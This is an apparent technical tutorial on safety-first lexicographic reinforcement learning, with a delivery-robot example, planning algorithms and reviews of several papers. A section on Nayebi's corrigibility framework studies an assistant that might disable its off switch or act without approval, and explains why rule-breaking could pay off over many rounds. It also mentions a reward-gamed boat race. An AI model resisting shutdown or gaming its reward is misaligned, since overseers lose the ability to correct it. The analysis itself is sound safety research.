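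Strict priority fits when no amount of task reward could justify the harm and the agent usually has several equally safe actions to choose from. Without such ties, the task reward has almost no influence. Strict priority is also the better choice when the environment is unknown or likely to change, because the order needs no recalibration when risks shrink or task rewards grow. If the safety values are noisy or never exactly equal, a small slack that treats nearly equal values as ties is better than a strict order, which would in practice rank actions by estimation error. The owner should then choose the slack as deliberately as a regulator would choose a limit.

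## Writing the safety reward

Under a strict priority, even the smallest difference in safety value overrides all lower-priority rewards, so details of the safety reward that would hardly matter in a weighted sum can determine what the agent does. The designer has to choose what to score, how many kinds of harm to rank separately, and whether the ranking stays the same in every situation.

### What to score

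The simplest safety reward scores a single event that ends the episode, like the delivery robot's -1 for a collision. This suits harm so serious that nothing later could make up for it, such as the catastrophes in the Safety First axiom of Shakerinava and colleagues.

An accumulating penalty, such as -1 for each scuffed wall or each second the robot blocks a fire door, suits harm that can recur or build up. The safety value is then the expected discounted amount of harm. This expectation doesn't distinguish frequent small harm from rare large harm, so one certain scuff scores the same as a 1 per cent chance of a hundred scuffs. A designer who cares about the difference has to penalize a large accident more heavily than the sum of its small harms.

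Both approaches require a list of harms drawn up in advance. A side-effect measure instead penalises changes to the environment in general, on the assumption that disruption the task doesn't require is usually unwelcome. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021), in *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, compute such a penalty directly from the observed state and combine it with the task reward through several lexicographic rules. Their penalty is potential-based, which means that it depends on changes in a score $\Phi(s)$ attached to each state. In the standard form, a move from $s$ to $s'$ earns

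$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The discounted sum of these rewards over an episode of $T$ steps is $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$, because the intermediate terms cancel. Suppose the robot pushes a trolley aside to get past, which lowers $\Phi$ from 0 to -1, and puts it back on the next step. It earns -0.9 for the first move and 1 for the second, which discounting reduces to 0.9, so the total is zero. A plain penalty of -1 for moving the trolley would give the robot no reason to put it back.

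Any side-effect measure needs a baseline to compare the world with and a way to measure distance from it. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) shows that a poor choice of either can create bad incentives. Suppose a robot is penalized for any difference from how its building was that morning. A cleaner who throws out a box lowers the robot's score, so the robot has a reason to stop the cleaner. The paper instead uses a baseline in which the agent does nothing at the current step while the rest of the world carries on. It measures deviation by how much the agent's action affects which states can still be reached.

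Temporal logic can exactly state requirements that concern the whole course of events, such as "never enter the ward before disinfecting" or "keep visiting every room". Software translates the formula into an automaton, a machine that reads events and tracks which parts of the requirement are still outstanding. Adding the automaton's state to the state of the MDP lets the agent decide from the current state alone. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Lexicographic Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2021) ranks several such requirements. The agent maximises the probability of satisfying the first requirement, then maximises the probability of satisfying the second without lowering the probability of satisfying the first.

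*Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) ranks an ordinary discounted reward below a temporal-logic requirement. In its example, a robot earns a reward for each round of four rooms in an office, but an electrical wire dangles between rooms A and B. The robot can try to fix the wire, with a one-in-five chance of wrecking itself, or reach B the long way round and then retrace its steps. If the rooms form a square, the long round covers six sides and the short one four, so a robot that survives the repair completes 1.5 times as many rounds in the same time. With almost no discounting, the repair has $0.8 \times 1.5 = 1.2$ times the expected reward of the long way, and heavier discounting raises this ratio. The top-ranked requirement is to keep completing rounds forever. The long way satisfies it with probability 1 and the repair with probability 0.8, so the robot takes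 the long way.

### How many levels to rank

Harms trade off against each other only when they share a component of the reward. If a collision with a person scores -1 and a scuffed wall scores -0.01 in the same component, the robot treats a hundred scuffs as equivalent to one collision. If collisions rank first and scuffs second, in separate components, the robot will accept any number of scuffs to avoid the slightest risk to a person. Two harms belong in the same component only if the designer can defend an exchange rate between them.

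Each added level also reduces the influence of the levels below it. If scuffed walls had their own level above the task, a tiny difference in scuff risk would send the robot to the lift instead of the ramp. Such minor harms therefore belong in the task reward.

### Orders that change with the situation

A fixed order of objectives may not suit every setting an agent works in. Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian (2025), in *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, assign each state to a context, and each context has its own order of objectives and reward functions. When a state fits several contexts, a ranking of the contexts determines which one applies. Wray and colleagues had already let the order vary between states, but Rustagi and colleagues add a way to find and repair conflicts between the resulting policies.

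Such clashes can arise even when each policy is sensible by itself. Suppose a robot in a lobby can reach its goal through a crowded corridor or by a longer side route. Speed ranks first in the lobby's context, and safety ranks first in the corridor's. The fastest plan from the lobby is to enter the corridor, but the safest move from the corridor is to return to the lobby, so the robot goes back and forth forever. Either order would have taken it to the goal if applied everywhere.

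The planner first computes a policy for each context as if that context covered the whole environment. It then merges these policies, taking each state's action from the policy for that state's context. To detect conflicts, it evaluates the merged policy with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. If a state's value is 0, the merged policy has no chance of reaching the goal from there, which Rustagi and colleagues define as a conflict.

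To resolve a conflict, the planner replans the lowest-ranked context involved and all those below it, keeping the actions in higher-ranked contexts fixed. If a conflict remains, it includes the next context up and tries again. In the lobby example, the corridor's context ranks higher, so its rule to turn back stays fixed. The corridor then no longer leads to the goal, so the new plan for the lobby takes the side route.

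This is guaranteed to work only if some conflict-free policy exists under the given ranking of contexts. The published algorithm returns its last policy even if the final check fails, so a user should look at the result of that check.

Rustagi and colleagues tested the planner in three simulated settings: an underwater robot collecting samples, a warehouse robot and a semi-autonomous taxi. Each entry below gives the percentage of conflicts followed by the percentage of goals reached, averaged over 100 trials in five versions of the setting.

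| Method | Underwater robot | Warehouse | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic planning, one context after another | 40.4 / 39.2 | 34.2 / 28.3 | 13.1 / 88.7 |
| Neural network with context-dependent weights | 28.7 / 62.4 | 11.2 / 94.1 | 4.2 / 98.6 |
| Merged policy without conflict resolution | 19.8 / 88.4 | 34.2 / 83 | 6.7 / 95.2 |
| Merged policy with conflict resolution | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
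| The same, with contexts inferred from demonstrations | 0 / 97.2 | 0 / 96.4 | 0 / 62.8 |

In the last row, the planner had to infer each state's context from ten expert demonstrations. It sometimes inferred the wrong one, so the taxi reached its goal in only 62.8 per cent of trials, with wide variation. The conflict count was still zero because the check counts only states with no chance of reaching the goal. In a test with a small wheeled robot in a mock warehouse, the merged policy did well on all objectives with conflict resolution but failed to reach the goal without it.

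These results show that the planner avoids dead ends, but they are weaker evidence of safety. The main comparison scores each method on its worst objective, which rewards balance, whereas a strict priority neglects lower objectives when it has to. The contexts also need not put safety first. In the driving example of Rustagi and colleagues, the car ranks travel time above safety on the highway because highways are usually free of pedestrians. If a pedestrian is there anyway, or the car mistakes a town street for a highway, it will rank travel time above safety where safety should come first. A more cautious design would keep safety first in every context and vary only the order of the other objectives.

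### Errors of grading, inaction and discounting

A more detailed safety reward can make the agent worse at its task without making anyone safer. Suppose a robot can take a ramp or a lift, and its safety reward is the distance it keeps from the nearest person. If the ramp takes it within 1.20 metres of someone and the lift keeps it 1.21 metres away, the robot takes the lift, even if the ramp is much faster. Two routes almost never tie when distance is measured this finely, so the task reward almost never affects the choice.

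Coarse grades make ties more common. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) uses three grades in a small simulated world where people ask an agent for water, which may be clean or poisoned. The agent has two steps to serve each request and also has its own task. Harmless outcomes score 1, missed requests 0.2 and poisonings 0. An action's value is the grade the agent can guarantee by acting well afterwards. The agent may take any action with a value of at least 0.5. If there are none, it must choose among those with the highest value.

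Worst-case grades often tie because they ignore probabilities, so they can hide large differences in risk. If the ramp and the lift were closed, the delivery robot's two remaining routes would both have a collision as their worst case. They would tie, and the robot would take the far riskier crowded corridor for its slightly higher task value. Expected values, by contrast, rarely tie even when the reward is coarse, so a designer who uses them will usually still need some slack or a threshold.

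The second error is to write a safety reward that an agent can satisfy by doing nothing. If the reward penalizes only collisions, waiting at the depot is perfectly safe, so the robot stays there whenever every route carries some risk.

Besides allowing slack, the designer can count failure to act as harm where it really is harm, as Balogh does with missed requests. If the parcel contains an asthma inhaler, the designer might score a failed delivery at -0.2 in the safety component. Ignoring discounting, the robot then sets out whenever some route has a collision risk below 20 per cent, and takes the safest route. The -0.2 determines how much collision risk the robot will accept to deliver the medicine, so it needs as much thought as any weight.

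A temporal-logic requirement can also rule out idleness. Hahn and colleagues (2023) discuss a boat-racing game that rewards hitting targets but not finishing the race, and suggest requiring the boat to finish eventually. For a safety-first agent, such a requirement should rank below the one that protects people, because otherwise the agent would accept danger to them to make progress.

The third error is to discount harm so heavily that late accidents barely count. With a discount factor of 0.9, a collision 22 steps away has a weight of $0.9^{22}$, or about 0.098. Compare a route that has a 1 per cent chance of an immediate collision with one that has a 10 per cent chance of a collision 22 steps later:

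$$-0.01 \quad\text{against}\quad -0.10 \times 0.098 = -0.0098$$

The safety-first agent picks the second route, which is ten times as dangerous. Potential-based penalties have the same weakness. If the robot leaves the trolley out of place, the total penalty is $0.9^T$, which is also about a tenth in a 22-step episode.

Balogh's world illustrates the extreme case of an agent that grades only the immediate step. When the water is poisoned and two steps remain, the agent can continue its own task without harming anyone on that step, so the step scores 1. But it will then not have time to both replace the water and serve the request, so the grade it can guarantee falls to 0.2. Replacing the water immediately keeps the guaranteed grade at 1. In Balogh's experiments, agents that looked ahead caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes, while removing the lookahead allowed requests to go unserved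 when the agent could have met them.

The easiest correction is to give safety its own discount factor, closer to 1. At 0.999, a collision 22 steps away keeps about 98 per cent of its weight. The finite-weight proof assumed one discount factor for both rewards, so it no longer applies as it stands, but a lexicographic method does not need it.

Removing the discount works for tasks that are sure to end. In a task that could go on forever, a robot with a 0.1 per cent chance of collision per step and one with a 1 per cent chance will both collide eventually, so their undiscounted safety values tie at -1. If the robot can carry on after an accident, the long-run rate of accidents is a better measure. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) uses long-run average reward to learn certain temporal-logic requirements.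 This worked better than methods based on discounting on its benchmarks of continuing tasks.

### A proposal with five ranked components

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) applies ranked rewards to corrigibility, meaning that an agent accepts correction and shutdown. In its off-switch game, an assistant proposes an action to a human overseer, then either waits for approval, disables the switch and acts anyway, or shuts itself down. If the assistant waits, the overseer either approves the action or switches the assistant off. The assistant can also send messages, and neither side sees the full state of the world.

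| Rank | Component | What it scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deference | +1 for waiting, -1 for acting without approval or shutting itself down |
| 2 | Switch access | Minus any change the assistant causes in the expected working of the off switch |
| 3 | Truthfulness | +1 if every statement it makes is true, -1 otherwise |
| 4 | Low impact | Minus the average change in a set of other measures, such as whether shutdown remains possible |
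| 5 | Task | Usefulness, between $-B$ and $B$ |

The first version of the low-impact component compared the world after an action with the world before it, so changes that would have happened anyway could count against the assistant. The version Nayebi published in 2026 compares the world after an action with what would have happened if the assistant had done nothing at that step, as Krakovna and colleagues recommend.

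Although Nayebi calls the combination lexicographic, the assistant maximises a weighted sum with weights $\alpha_1 > \dots > \alpha_5 > 0$. Three conditions keep the weights far enough apart:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\alpha_1 &> \alpha_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5 \\
\alpha_3 &> \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5 \\
\alpha_4 &> \frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,\alpha_5
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $|c_{\min}|$ is the smallest nonzero impact penalty. With $B = 1$ and $|c_{\min}| = 0.1$, the weights 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 meet all three conditions. If the smallest penalty were 0.001, $\alpha_4$ would have to exceed 2,000, for the same reason that tiny collision risks required huge weights in the robot problem. Nayebi suggests rounding impact penalties up to fixed steps, so that none is too small.

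For a single round, Nayebi proves that every optimal policy waits for approval, leaves the switch working, tells the truth, incurs no impact penalty and otherwise does the task as well as it can. To prove this, Nayebi takes a policy that sometimes breaks a rule, replaces the offending choice, and shows that the gain is larger than any possible loss in the lower-weighted rewards. The proof assumes that a truthful message with no impact penalty is always available. The result on waiting for approval follows quite directly from the scoring, since the reward for waiting has the largest weight.

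An assistant can obey every rule and still do harm. This happens, for example, if an action is worth -2, shutdown is worth -1 and the overseer approves everything. Nayebi can therefore guarantee a benefit only if the overseer is vigilant, meaning that they switch the assistant off whenever acting is expected to be worse than shutdown. Shutdown must also have an expected value of at least zero.

A second theorem allows for errors in learning and planning. The chance of breaking a rule is at most a constant times the total error, and the constant is about 11 for the weights above. Keeping that chance below 1 per cent requires a total error below 0.0009, less than a thousandth of the largest task reward. The abstract describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, but the theorem requires a bound that holds for every history. A neural network with a small average error can still be badly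 wrong in rare situations, which may be the most important ones for safety.

The extension to many rounds is much weaker. Breaking a rule now might pay off later, so the immediate loss from breaking it has to exceed anything the assistant could gain afterwards. The theorem requires each safety margin to be larger than

$$\frac{2B_{\max}\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

where $B_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in one round. With the weights above and a discount factor of 0.9, this comes to 1,818, while the margin for deference is 1. Other weights cannot fix the problem. No margin can exceed $2B_{\max}$, and the required amount is at least that much whenever the discount factor is one half or more. Nayebi acknowledges the difficulty in an appendix and proposes clipping the rewards. But clipping every round to the same range shrinks the margin along with the future gains, so the condition still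 fails.

The guarantee of benefit over many rounds is also nearly vacuous. It requires the worst expected task reward in any safe round to equal the maximum, $B$, and the permitted error is then zero. Nayebi separately proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent, including one that an attacker has altered, will ever break the rules.

The list of components is still a useful starting point for designers, and the single-round theorem clearly shows how far apart the weights must be, but neither provides a ready-made safety reward for an agent that plans ahead. The 2025 version calls the framework "implementable", while the 2026 version says that it is not a turn-key solution for current language models and that the next step is to learn the components well.

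### Harm that the reward misses

No ordering of objectives can make up for a safety reward that leaves out a harm or measures it wrongly. Suppose the delivery robot detects collisions only with a front bumper, but people in the crowded corridor usually knock against its sides. The corridor's recorded safety value is then 0 instead of -0.02, which ties with the ramp, so the robot takes the corridor for its higher task value (9.8 instead of 8). Removing all slack or putting a very large weight on safety would not change this choice, because the corridor's recorded safety value is already 0, the highest possible.

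Even rare false alarms can change the robot's route. If a bump in the ramp's floor sets off the sensor once in a thousand trips, a robot with no slack will always take the lift. In a weighted sum, the effect of such an error depends on the weight, but in the top-ranked component the error overrides the task.

Side-effect measures catch some harms that nobody thought to list, but only if the harm changes something the agent observes and the measure counts. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) points out that a designer must specify how a system should behave in its environment generally, as well as what matters for the task, and that this is hard to do fully. Balogh grades harm by the observed condition of the person affected. That observation can still be wrong, but the agent gains nothing from a thank-you or a report of success, because neither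 counts as evidence of help.

A designer can also look for harms missing from the reward by evaluating the agent with a separate measure. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues trained their agents on a deliberately incomplete task reward, then evaluated them with a performance function that represented the behaviour the researchers wanted. For the delivery robot, a designer could watch video of its trips and count the collisions that the bumper did not register.

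## Computing a safety-first policy when the model is known

If the designer knows the transition probabilities and rewards, a planner can compute the policy before the robot's first trip, so the robot doesn't bump into people while learning. The standard method is lexicographic value iteration, which Wray and colleagues published in 2015. It runs ordinary value iteration once for each objective, in order of priority, and each run narrows the set of actions available to the next.

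### The procedure

Value iteration begins with a guess at the value of every state, usually zero. It sweeps through the states, replacing each value with the highest action value that the current guess implies, and stops when the values hardly change. With safety ranked above the task, the lexicographic version has four steps:

1. Run value iteration on the safety reward with every action available. This gives the highest attainable safety value $V_1(s)$ in each state and the action values $Q_1(s,a)$ that go with it.
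2. In each state, keep the permitted actions, $A_2(s) = \{a : V_1(s) - Q_1(s,a) \le \eta\}$, where $\eta$ is the per-step slack.
3. Run value iteration on the task reward, but take each maximum over $A_2(s)$ only.
4. In each state, choose the permitted action with the highest task value.

To handle a third objective, the planner restricts $A_2(s)$ to the actions whose task value is close enough to the best, then solves for the third reward over those actions. If the order of objectives differs between parts of the state space, the planner solves one part at a time, holding the values elsewhere fixed, and cycles through the parts until nothing changes.

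### The robot problem by hand

At the junction, the safety values are 0 for the ramp and the lift and -0.001 for the shortcut. The best of these is 0, so from the depot the side corridor has a safety value of $0.9 \times 0 = 0$, compared with -0.02 for the crowded corridor. These values don't depend on the slack, which affects only the steps that follow.

| Per-step slack | Permitted at the junction | Permitted at the depot | Route chosen | Safety value | Task value |
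|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ramp, lift | Side corridor | Side corridor, ramp | 0 | 8 |
| 0.002 | Ramp, lift, shortcut | Side corridor | Side corridor, shortcut | -0.0009 | 9.7892 |
| 0.025 | Ramp, lift, shortcut | Both corridors | Crowded corridor | -0.02 | 9.8 |

With no slack, the task stage compares the ramp, worth 10, with the lift, worth 6, so the junction is worth 10. Only one action remains at the depot, and it is worth $-1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 8$.

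A total slack of 0.02 gives a per-step slack of $0.1 \times 0.02 = 0.002$. This allows the shortcut but not the crowded corridor, as the total slack of 0.015 did in the earlier example. The junction now has a value of 11.988 and the depot has a value of 9.7892.

A per-step slack of 0.025, which corresponds to a total slack of 0.25, also permits the crowded corridor. The robot takes it because 9.8 is more than 9.7892. An owner who meant 0.025 as the total but entered it as the per-step slack would authorise ten times the intended risk.

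The planner's output can also mislead the designer about risk. At the depot, $V_1$ is 0 in all three cases because step 1 computes it for the safest policy, which may differ from the policy that step 4 returns. To find the robot's actual risk, the designer has to evaluate the returned policy separately on the safety reward.

### Why the loss stays within the total slack

Let $\pi$ be the finished policy and let $L$ be its largest loss of safety value in any state, compared with the safest policy. In a given state $s$, the loss splits into two parts:

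$$V_1(s) - V_1^\pi(s) = \big[V_1(s) - Q_1(s,\pi(s))\big] + \big[Q_1(s,\pi(s)) - V_1^\pi(s)\big]$$

The first bracket is what the agent gives up by its choice of action now. It is at most $\eta$, because $\pi(s)$ is a permitted action. The second bracket compares two futures that begin with the same action, so the immediate rewards cancel and only the discounted difference afterwards remains:

$$Q_1(s,\pi(s)) - V_1^\pi(s) = \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,\pi(s),s')\big[V_1(s') - V_1^\pi(s')\big] \le \gamma L$$

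This holds in every state, including the one where the loss is largest, so $L \le \eta + \gamma L$, which gives $L \le \eta/(1-\gamma)$. Setting $\eta = (1-\gamma)\delta$ keeps the loss within the total slack $\delta$. The same argument applies to lower-ranked objectives, except that their losses are measured from the best value attainable with the actions still permitted.

The bound allows for an agent that gives up the full $\eta$ at every step forever. Few agents lose nearly that much, and the robot used only 0.0009 of its 0.02 slack. Wray and colleagues note that a designer can relax the bound. If an episode has at most two decisions, as the robot's does, the loss is at most $\eta + 0.9\eta = 1.9\eta$, so a total slack of 0.02 allows a per-step slack of about 0.0105 without breaking the guarantee.

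### Convergence and ties

Value iteration works because each sweep is a contraction, meaning that two guesses that differ by at most $d$ before the sweep differ by at most $\gamma d$ after it. This holds because each action value discounts the guess by $\gamma$, and the maximum over a set of actions cannot change by more than the largest change in any of their values. With a discount factor of 0.9, 22 sweeps cut the initial error to about a tenth, and 44 cut it to about a hundredth.

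In the task stage, this argument also requires both guesses to use the same set of actions when taking the maximum. That set depends on the safety values, so it isn't fixed until the safety stage has finished. Suppose both stages ran together, starting from a pessimistic guess of -1 for the junction's safety value. The side corridor would at first have a safety value of -0.9, leaving the crowded corridor as the only permitted action and giving the depot a task value of 9.8. One sweep later, the junction's safety value would be 0, the planner would switch to the side corridor, and the depot's task value would drop to 8. Near a tie, a tiny change in the safety values can add or remove a permitted action and change the task values by a large amount. Wray and colleagues therefore prove that each stage converges on the assumption that all higher-priority stages have already converged.

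In practice, a planner stops value iteration before it fully converges. If no value changes by more than $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ in a sweep, every value is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value. Such small errors rarely matter in an ordinary MDP, but here they can make tied actions appear unequal.

For example, suppose the ramp and the lift are closed, and the junction has a slow automatic door as well as the shortcut. Each attempt at the door has an even chance of getting the robot through, with a collision probability of 0.0011 if it does. Otherwise the robot is still at the junction one step later. The door's safety value $v$ satisfies

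$$v = 0.5 \times (-0.0011) + 0.5 \times 0.9\,v$$

which gives $v = -0.001$, an exact tie with the shortcut. But value iteration starting from zero produces -0.00055, then -0.0007975, then about -0.00091, and so on. The door therefore looks slightly safer than the shortcut after every sweep, until the computer runs out of digits. A planner with no slack would rule out the shortcut and leave the robot waiting at the door, whatever that cost in task value.

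Rounding has a similar effect. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly larger than 0.3, so two routes with the same total risk may not tie if the planner adds up their risks differently.

A tolerance of the right size solves both problems. When the safety values are accurate to within $\varepsilon$, the gap between two action values can be wrong by up to $2\gamma\varepsilon$. The tolerance must be at least that large to preserve true ties, but small enough that the planner still detects the smallest difference that matters. With the earlier tolerance of 0.0005 and the shortcut's gap of 0.001, $\varepsilon$ must be below about 0.00028. The planner should therefore keep sweeping until no safety value changes by more than about 0.00003.

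### When the order differs between states

If safety ranks first everywhere, the planner solves the whole state space as one part, and the convergence argument is complete. If the order of objectives varies between states, Wray and colleagues need a further assumption, which they call proper partitions. The part with the largest error must converge first and then stay fixed while the others converge. This can happen when one part contains the goal and its values do not depend on the other parts.

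The assumption can fail when two parts depend on each other. In the following example, the agent can stay in its current state or move to the other one, and the discount factor is 0.9. Each pair gives the rewards on objectives 1 and 2.

| State | Objective ranked first | Reward for staying | Reward for moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 3) |
| B | 2 | (2, 1) | (0, 0) |

Suppose the current plan is to stay in B. From A, moving is worth 18 on objective 1 and staying is worth 10, so the planner changes A's action to moving. Now an agent in B can earn 3 on objective 2 each time it goes round through A. Moving from B is worth 14.2 and staying is worth 10, so the planner changes B's action to moving. But the agent then earns nothing on objective 1 by moving from A, so staying there becomes better. Once it stays in A, the agent gains nothing by leaving B, and the planner returns to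 the original plan.

No choice of actions suits both states, so the planner never converges. This differs from the earlier result that there may be no weighted sum that reproduces such a policy, because here no such policy exists. A designer who varies the order should limit the number of rounds and check whether the values have stopped changing. The contextual planner of Rustagi and colleagues avoids endless revision by ranking the contexts and keeping the higher-ranked ones fixed.

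### The driving experiment

Wray and colleagues tested their planner on road maps of parts of ten American cities. The car can drive itself on roads with a speed limit of at least 30 miles per hour, and a person has to drive on the rest. The state includes the current and previous intersections, whether the driver is tired, and whether the car is driving itself. At each intersection the planner chooses the next road and, where possible, whether to switch on self-driving. An attentive driver becomes tired with a probability of 0.1 per move.

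The two costs are time and fatigue. The time cost is the number of seconds on each road plus 5 seconds for lights, turns or traffic. The fatigue cost is also proportional to time on the road, but it is negligible unless a tired person is driving. Time ranks first, with 10 seconds of slack, when the driver is attentive, and fatigue ranks first when the driver is tired.

On a map of the area north of Boston Common, the policy took a direct route when the driver was attentive and a longer route with self-driving when the driver was tired. In the model, drivers can become tired but never attentive again, so the tired states do not depend on the attentive ones. The planner can therefore solve the tired states first, as the partition assumption requires.

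The table gives run times in seconds for six of the cities, from 2015 tests on a laptop processor (CPU) and a laptop graphics card (GPU).

| City | States | Weighted sum, CPU | Lexicographic, CPU | Lexicographic, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 400 | 1.5 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Austin | 1,880 | 99 | 433 | 30 |
| San Francisco | 2,016 | 4,236 | 4,686 | 159 |
| Los Angeles | 2,188 | 119 | 274 | 38 |
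| Boston | 2,764 | 10,596 | 11,481 | 393 |
| New York | 3,608 | 14,522 | 16,219 | 526 |

Across all ten cities, the lexicographic planner took only 1.1 to 4.4 times as long as a weighted-sum planner on the same processor. The graphics card was about 30 times faster than the CPU on the three slowest maps but slightly slower on the smallest. The number of states is a poor guide to run time, since San Francisco took 17 times as long as the larger Los Angeles map.

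The experiment provides less evidence about safety. The costs assume that self-driving is safer for a tired driver, and the evidence for the resulting behaviour is an example map rather than a count of accidents or of hours driven while tired.

### Slack for the policy as a whole

The per-step rule can be very strict. With a total slack of 10 seconds, it allows one second per intersection at a discount factor of 0.9 and a tenth of a second at 0.99. In the robot example, the crowded corridor has the highest task value and is just within the total slack of 0.02, but the per-step limit of 0.002 rules it out. The rule reserves the rest of the slack for later decisions, but there are none because the corridor ends the episode.

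Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein showed in 2015 that policies found with the per-step rule can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy within the total slack, according to *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* (Miura, Wray and Zilberstein, 2022). For example, the rule would exclude the crowded corridor even if its task value were 9,800.

Pineda and colleagues proposed solving a series of constrained MDPs instead. The planner finds the best safety value from the starting state, then maximises the task value over all policies whose safety value from that state is at most $\delta$ lower. A third objective adds a further constraint. Each problem is a linear program, whose variables are the expected discounted number of times the agent takes each action. For the robot, writing $x$ for these numbers, the second program is

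$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise} \quad & 9.8\,x_{\text{crowded}} - x_{\text{side}} + 10\,x_{\text{ramp}} + 6\,x_{\text{lift}} + 11.988\,x_{\text{shortcut}} \\
\text{subject to} \quad & x_{\text{crowded}} + x_{\text{side}} = 1 \\
& x_{\text{ramp}} + x_{\text{lift}} + x_{\text{shortcut}} = 0.9\,x_{\text{side}} \\
& 0.02\,x_{\text{crowded}} + 0.001\,x_{\text{shortcut}} \le \delta
\end{aligned}
$$

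with no variable below zero. The two equalities say that the robot leaves the depot once and that it leaves the junction as often as it arrives there, after discounting. The last line is the safety limit. Dividing each action's number by the total for its state gives the probability of choosing it.

With $\delta = 0.02$, the robot takes the crowded corridor. With $\delta = 0.015$, it mixes the crowded corridor with the shortcut, as it did under a fixed risk limit, and runs nearly 17 times the shortcut's risk for an extra 0.008 of task value. The per-step rule, given the same total slack, always chooses the shortcut. A designer who cares mainly about safety may prefer the per-step rule for that reason, but neither method weighs the gain in task value against the added risk, so the rule's strictness here is accidental.

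With slack, the best policy may also need to be randomised, as in constrained MDPs. Under a strict order, randomising does not improve the best achievable result, and *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (2025) proves this for a broad class of payoffs beyond discounted sums. A designer who allows slack may still want a deterministic policy, perhaps because it is easier to explain. But Pineda and colleagues showed that finding the best one is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem.

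The linear program covers every state, including those the agent would never visit. Miura and colleagues therefore start from the initial state and add other states only when the best policy found so far reaches them. They use optimistic cost estimates for unexplored states, which ensures that they do not overlook a better policy.

On a simulated racetrack with 74,636 states, the basic search took 23 seconds and generated 3,766 states, while the full program took 362 seconds. In search-and-rescue problems with about 88 million states, the full program solved none of 30 instances within the limits of one hour and 2 gigabytes of memory, while the search methods solved 26 to 28. The advantage disappeared on a smaller track where the search had to explore about half of the states. The results of lexicographic value iteration tended to jump as the slack varied, while those of the whole-policy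 method changed more smoothly.

### Safety as a probability or a worst moment

Safety can also be scored by the probability that a system stays within a safe set of states for all $N$ steps, instead of by a discounted sum of penalties. Lesser and Abate give this probability top priority in *Multi-Objective Optimal Control with Safety as a Priority* (journal version 2018). The probability is the expectation of a product that is 1 if the system is safe at every step and 0 otherwise, so the usual Bellman equation does not apply to it directly. Lesser and Abate therefore add a flag to the state that records whether the system has ever left the safe set. A reward of 1, given at the end only if the system has never left the set, then has an expected value equal to the probability of staying safe. There is no discounting, so a late failure counts as much as an early one.

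Their planner works backwards from the last step, choosing the lowest-cost action among those whose safety probability is within a per-step slack of the best. Each decision can lower the safety probability by at most this slack, so setting it to the total slack divided by $N$ keeps the overall loss within the total. The planner then records the chosen action's safety value and uses it when planning earlier steps. The final safety value is therefore that of the policy the system will follow, unlike the 0 that lexicographic value iteration gives for the robot's depot.

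In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs*, Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues (2025) first minimise the expected value of the largest single cost on a route, such as the cost of the tightest gap a robot has to squeeze through, and then minimise total cost. The expected values of later states are not enough to compute the expected largest cost. Suppose a robot has already passed a gap with a cost of 30, and the cost ahead is equally likely to be 0 or 60. The largest cost on the route will be 30 or 60, with an average of 45. A planner that averaged the future cost before taking the maximum would get 30. Zhang and colleagues therefore add the largest cost so far to the state.

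Once the robot has incurred a penalty of 30, however, any move with a penalty of 30 or less leaves the top objective unchanged, and so does driving in circles. This kind of problem can arise whenever the planner does not discount. Suppose a robot's objectives are to avoid collisions, then to deliver the parcel eventually, then to save energy. Waiting one more step at the junction saves energy and leaves the probability of eventual delivery at 1, so the robot waits at every step and never delivers the parcel. Discounting prevents this, because one step of waiting lowers the value of a guaranteed delivery from 1 to 0.9. *Stochastic Games with Lexicographic Reachability-Safety Objectives* (2020) ranks requirements to reach or avoid certain states when an opponent also moves. It has to distinguish strategies that are optimal at each step from those that are optimal overall.

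Zhang and colleagues prevent circling with a deadline and a large penalty for missing it. In their test, a robot on a grid had 200 steps to reach a goal, and the penalty for missing the deadline was a million. Most cells carried a penalty of 20, and two gateways between the halves of the grid carried penalties of 90 and 30. The robot often slipped into the wrong cell, but it correctly took the gateway with the smaller penalty, and did so again when the researchers added instructions to visit certain cells in order and avoid another.

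The evidence is one sample route for each test, with no run times or comparison with another planner. This is enough to show that the method works on a small grid, but it provides little evidence about larger problems. The planner applies the tolerance at every step, so by the argument of Lesser and Abate, a 200-step plan could lose up to 200 times that amount. The penalty makes lateness unlikely, but no policy is certain to meet the deadline because any move can slip.

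### When the agent cannot observe the whole state

So far the robot has known exactly where it is and what lies ahead. If it has only noisy sensors, the problem is usually modeled as a partially observable MDP (POMDP). The agent keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state, and updates it after every observation. It then plans over beliefs instead of states.

Suppose the crowded corridor is sometimes empty and carries no risk then, and let $p$ be the robot's probability that it is crowded. The corridor's safety value is $-0.02p$. Without slack, the robot avoids the corridor whenever $p$ is above 0, and a fallible sensor never brings $p$ to 0. With a per-step slack of 0.002, the corridor is permitted when $p$ is 0.1 or less. If $p$ starts at 0.5 and the sensor is right three times in four, one reading of "empty" lowers $p$ to 0.25, and a second, independent one lowers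 it to 0.1, so the corridor is then permitted.

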